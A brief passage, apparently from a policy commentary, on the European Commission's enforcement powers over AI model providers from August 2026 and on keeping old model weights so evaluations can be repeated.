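Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and the AI Office may develop a common approach. That approach should include a rule on keeping old versions, because developers regularly retire models. Once the old weights are gone, nobody can repeat the comparison or check a difference that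 is noticed later.
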